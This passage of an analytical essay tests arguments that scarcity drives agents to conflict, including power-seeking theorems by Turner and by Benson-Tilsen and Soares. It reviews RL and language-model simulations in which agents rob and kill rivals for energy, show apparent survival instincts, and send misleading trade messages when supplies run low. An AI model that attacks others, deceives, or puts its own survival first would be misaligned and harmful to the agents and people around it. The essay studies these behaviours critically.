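One response to Turner uses an analogy from physics. An open sliding door connects two equal tanks of gas. If you close it, you will almost certainly not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles have that many there. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door fast enough could trap more, but the rarity of these arrangements still explains why you can't. On this view, real attempts to build powerful AI might similarly go badly because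 so many plans are dangerous. This is possible, but developers deliberately train their systems to favour some plans over others, so we would need evidence about what the training achieves.

Much of the dispute is about the word "psychology". Turner uses it broadly, for anything that affects how an AI system computes its next action, including its goals and its method of search. In that sense Turner is right, almost by definition. Bensinger and Davis are right if the word is used narrowly, for emotions, since their argument doesn't require the machine to feel hatred, pride or fear. The remaining disagreement is about how many ways of choosing plans would lead to harm, which can't be settled by looking at the plans alone.

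### Learning to fight over apples

Simulations let researchers change the amount of a resource while keeping the agents the same. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two simple learning agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple was worth 1 point and grew back after a set time. Each agent could also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice disappeared for a set time. Hits did not directly change either agent's score, so the only reason to fire was to collect apples without competition while the rival was gone.

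The agents began by acting at random and learned from 40 million steps of play. They fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. This supports the structural view better than most experiments with people do, because the programs had no emotions and had not been trained on any writing about war.

In another experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the agents instead of the environment. Agents that gave more weight to the future were more aggressive, because shooting a rival yields apples only later, when nobody else is there to pick them. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, because the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aim. When apples grew back faster than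 an agent could collect them, even patient agents didn't learn to attack.

Aggression depended on scarcity, but also on how the agents learned and how much weight they gave to future rewards. The designers had also given each agent the goal of collecting apples only for itself.

### Language models in a state of nature

Researchers have since run similar simulations with *language models*, programs trained on huge amounts of human writing to produce text. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) put nine characters in a world where they could farm, trade, rob or donate, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 choosing their actions. A character who gave in to a robber became that robber's subordinate, and in the basic version every character eventually came under a single ruler. Over 85 runs, robbery made up 39.1% of actions before there was a common ruler and 3.7% afterwards.

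Dai and colleagues wrote much of Hobbes's psychology into the instructions, so the result supports Hobbes less than it seems to. They told each character that it was self-centred, that glory mattered more than self-preservation, and that ethics did not restrain it. They also told any character with less than one unit of food to rob someone. Every character started with the same small supply in every run, so the simulation couldn't show what difference scarcity made.

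Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave eight language models much less direction. The instructions described the world and the possible actions, including killing another agent to get its energy. They included the fact that an agent without energy dies, but no instruction to survive. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source.

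OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two of Google's Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials for each model, so the exact rates don't mean much. The contrast between models is still informative because they all faced the same environment. In a separate simulation with regrowing food, GPT-4o's agents shared a lot and attacked only occasionally. Scarcity may therefore have made GPT-4o more violent, but it didn't have that effect on most of the models.

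Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the instructions, telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The energy, the weapons and the lack of an enforcer stayed the same, but GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. One Gemini model stopped attacking, and the other still attacked half the time.

Studies from 2026 don't agree on the effect of scarcity:

- In *TerraLingua* (2026), hostile acts were rare. The aggression score was 0.093 when food was abundant, higher than in most other conditions, while moderate scarcity encouraged the agents to coordinate. The highest score, 0.12, came when agents could not perceive the objects and messages that others had left behind.
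- *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of paid jobs from 12 to 6 a round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but three small models stayed active throughout, and two of them used their energy more efficiently than before when the agents were in a cooperative setting. (This is a measure of success, not of fighting.)
- *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that trading agents were more likely to send misleading or otherwise improper messages when their stock was low. The odds were 1.58 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 2.29. When other language models judged the messages, the estimates fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and neither clearly differed from no effect. The agents may have been lying to get supplies, or just failing to check facts.

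In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language models tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium when their instructions described several rounds and a chance for both sides to gain. The results depended on the model and the wording of the instructions.

The agents' instructions also mattered in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which put selfish and moral agents in the same scarce environment. The selfish agents were told to prioritise their own survival and reproduction, but not to attack each other. In one run, a selfish agent decided that another selfish agent was "most dangerous" and attacked it without provocation. The victim never fought back and kept trying to arrange joint hunts with the moral agents, who had formed a coalition and eventually killed the isolated attacker. The attack resembles Hobbes's anticipation, but agents with different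 instructions formed an alliance under the same scarcity.

### Can models trained on human text test the argument?

A language model is a poor example of an agent without human psychology, because it has learned from human stories, histories and arguments, many of them about people fighting when food runs out. If it attacks in a simulated famine, it may be producing what a human author would have written next. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing, but they also interpret GPT-4o's change under the game instruction as a sign of real survival instincts. Imitation is a simpler explanation and fits that change at least as well, since people write differently about games than about starvation.

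Violence by language models therefore can't show that scarcity leads agents without human motives to fight. Their restraint is more informative, because an argument about all agents has to hold for language models too. Five of the eight models didn't attack even when only one agent could survive for long. A defender of the argument could fairly answer that these models had no competing goals, since nobody had told them to stay alive. But anyone who gives that answer concedes that scarcity and the absence of an enforcer don't supply the goals.

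The apple-gathering programs are a better test of the claim, because they learned nothing from people except the scoring rule. Future tests could vary both the supply of apples and the scoring rule, for example by giving each program some credit for its rival's apples. If aggression still rose with scarcity under most scoring rules, the structural explanation would look much stronger.

### Assumptions about goals, resistance and choice

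Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an environment with no enforcer, where the agent can take resources without losing any and no one responds strategically. They also assume that the agent can predict the effects of its actions, has a use for more resources, cares less about other regions than about what it can gain by raiding them, and finds the best available strategy. To derive mutual conflict, we would have to add a second agent that can resist and a reason the two don't reach a settlement.

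Turner and colleagues and Tarsney assume less about the environment, but they still require that some choices leave more options open than others. They treat the agent's goals as unknown, with every outcome equally likely to be the one it prefers, and assume the agent chooses whatever best serves those goals. Neither set of theorems shows that one agent's gain in power must reduce another's.

The apple-gathering agents don't need to know or reason about each other's motives. Each is rewarded only for the apples it collects and learns by trial and error, and removing a rival leaves more apples for the other. In the simulations with language models, the agents' preferences and reasoning come partly from human writing and partly from their instructions, and changing either can change whether they fight.
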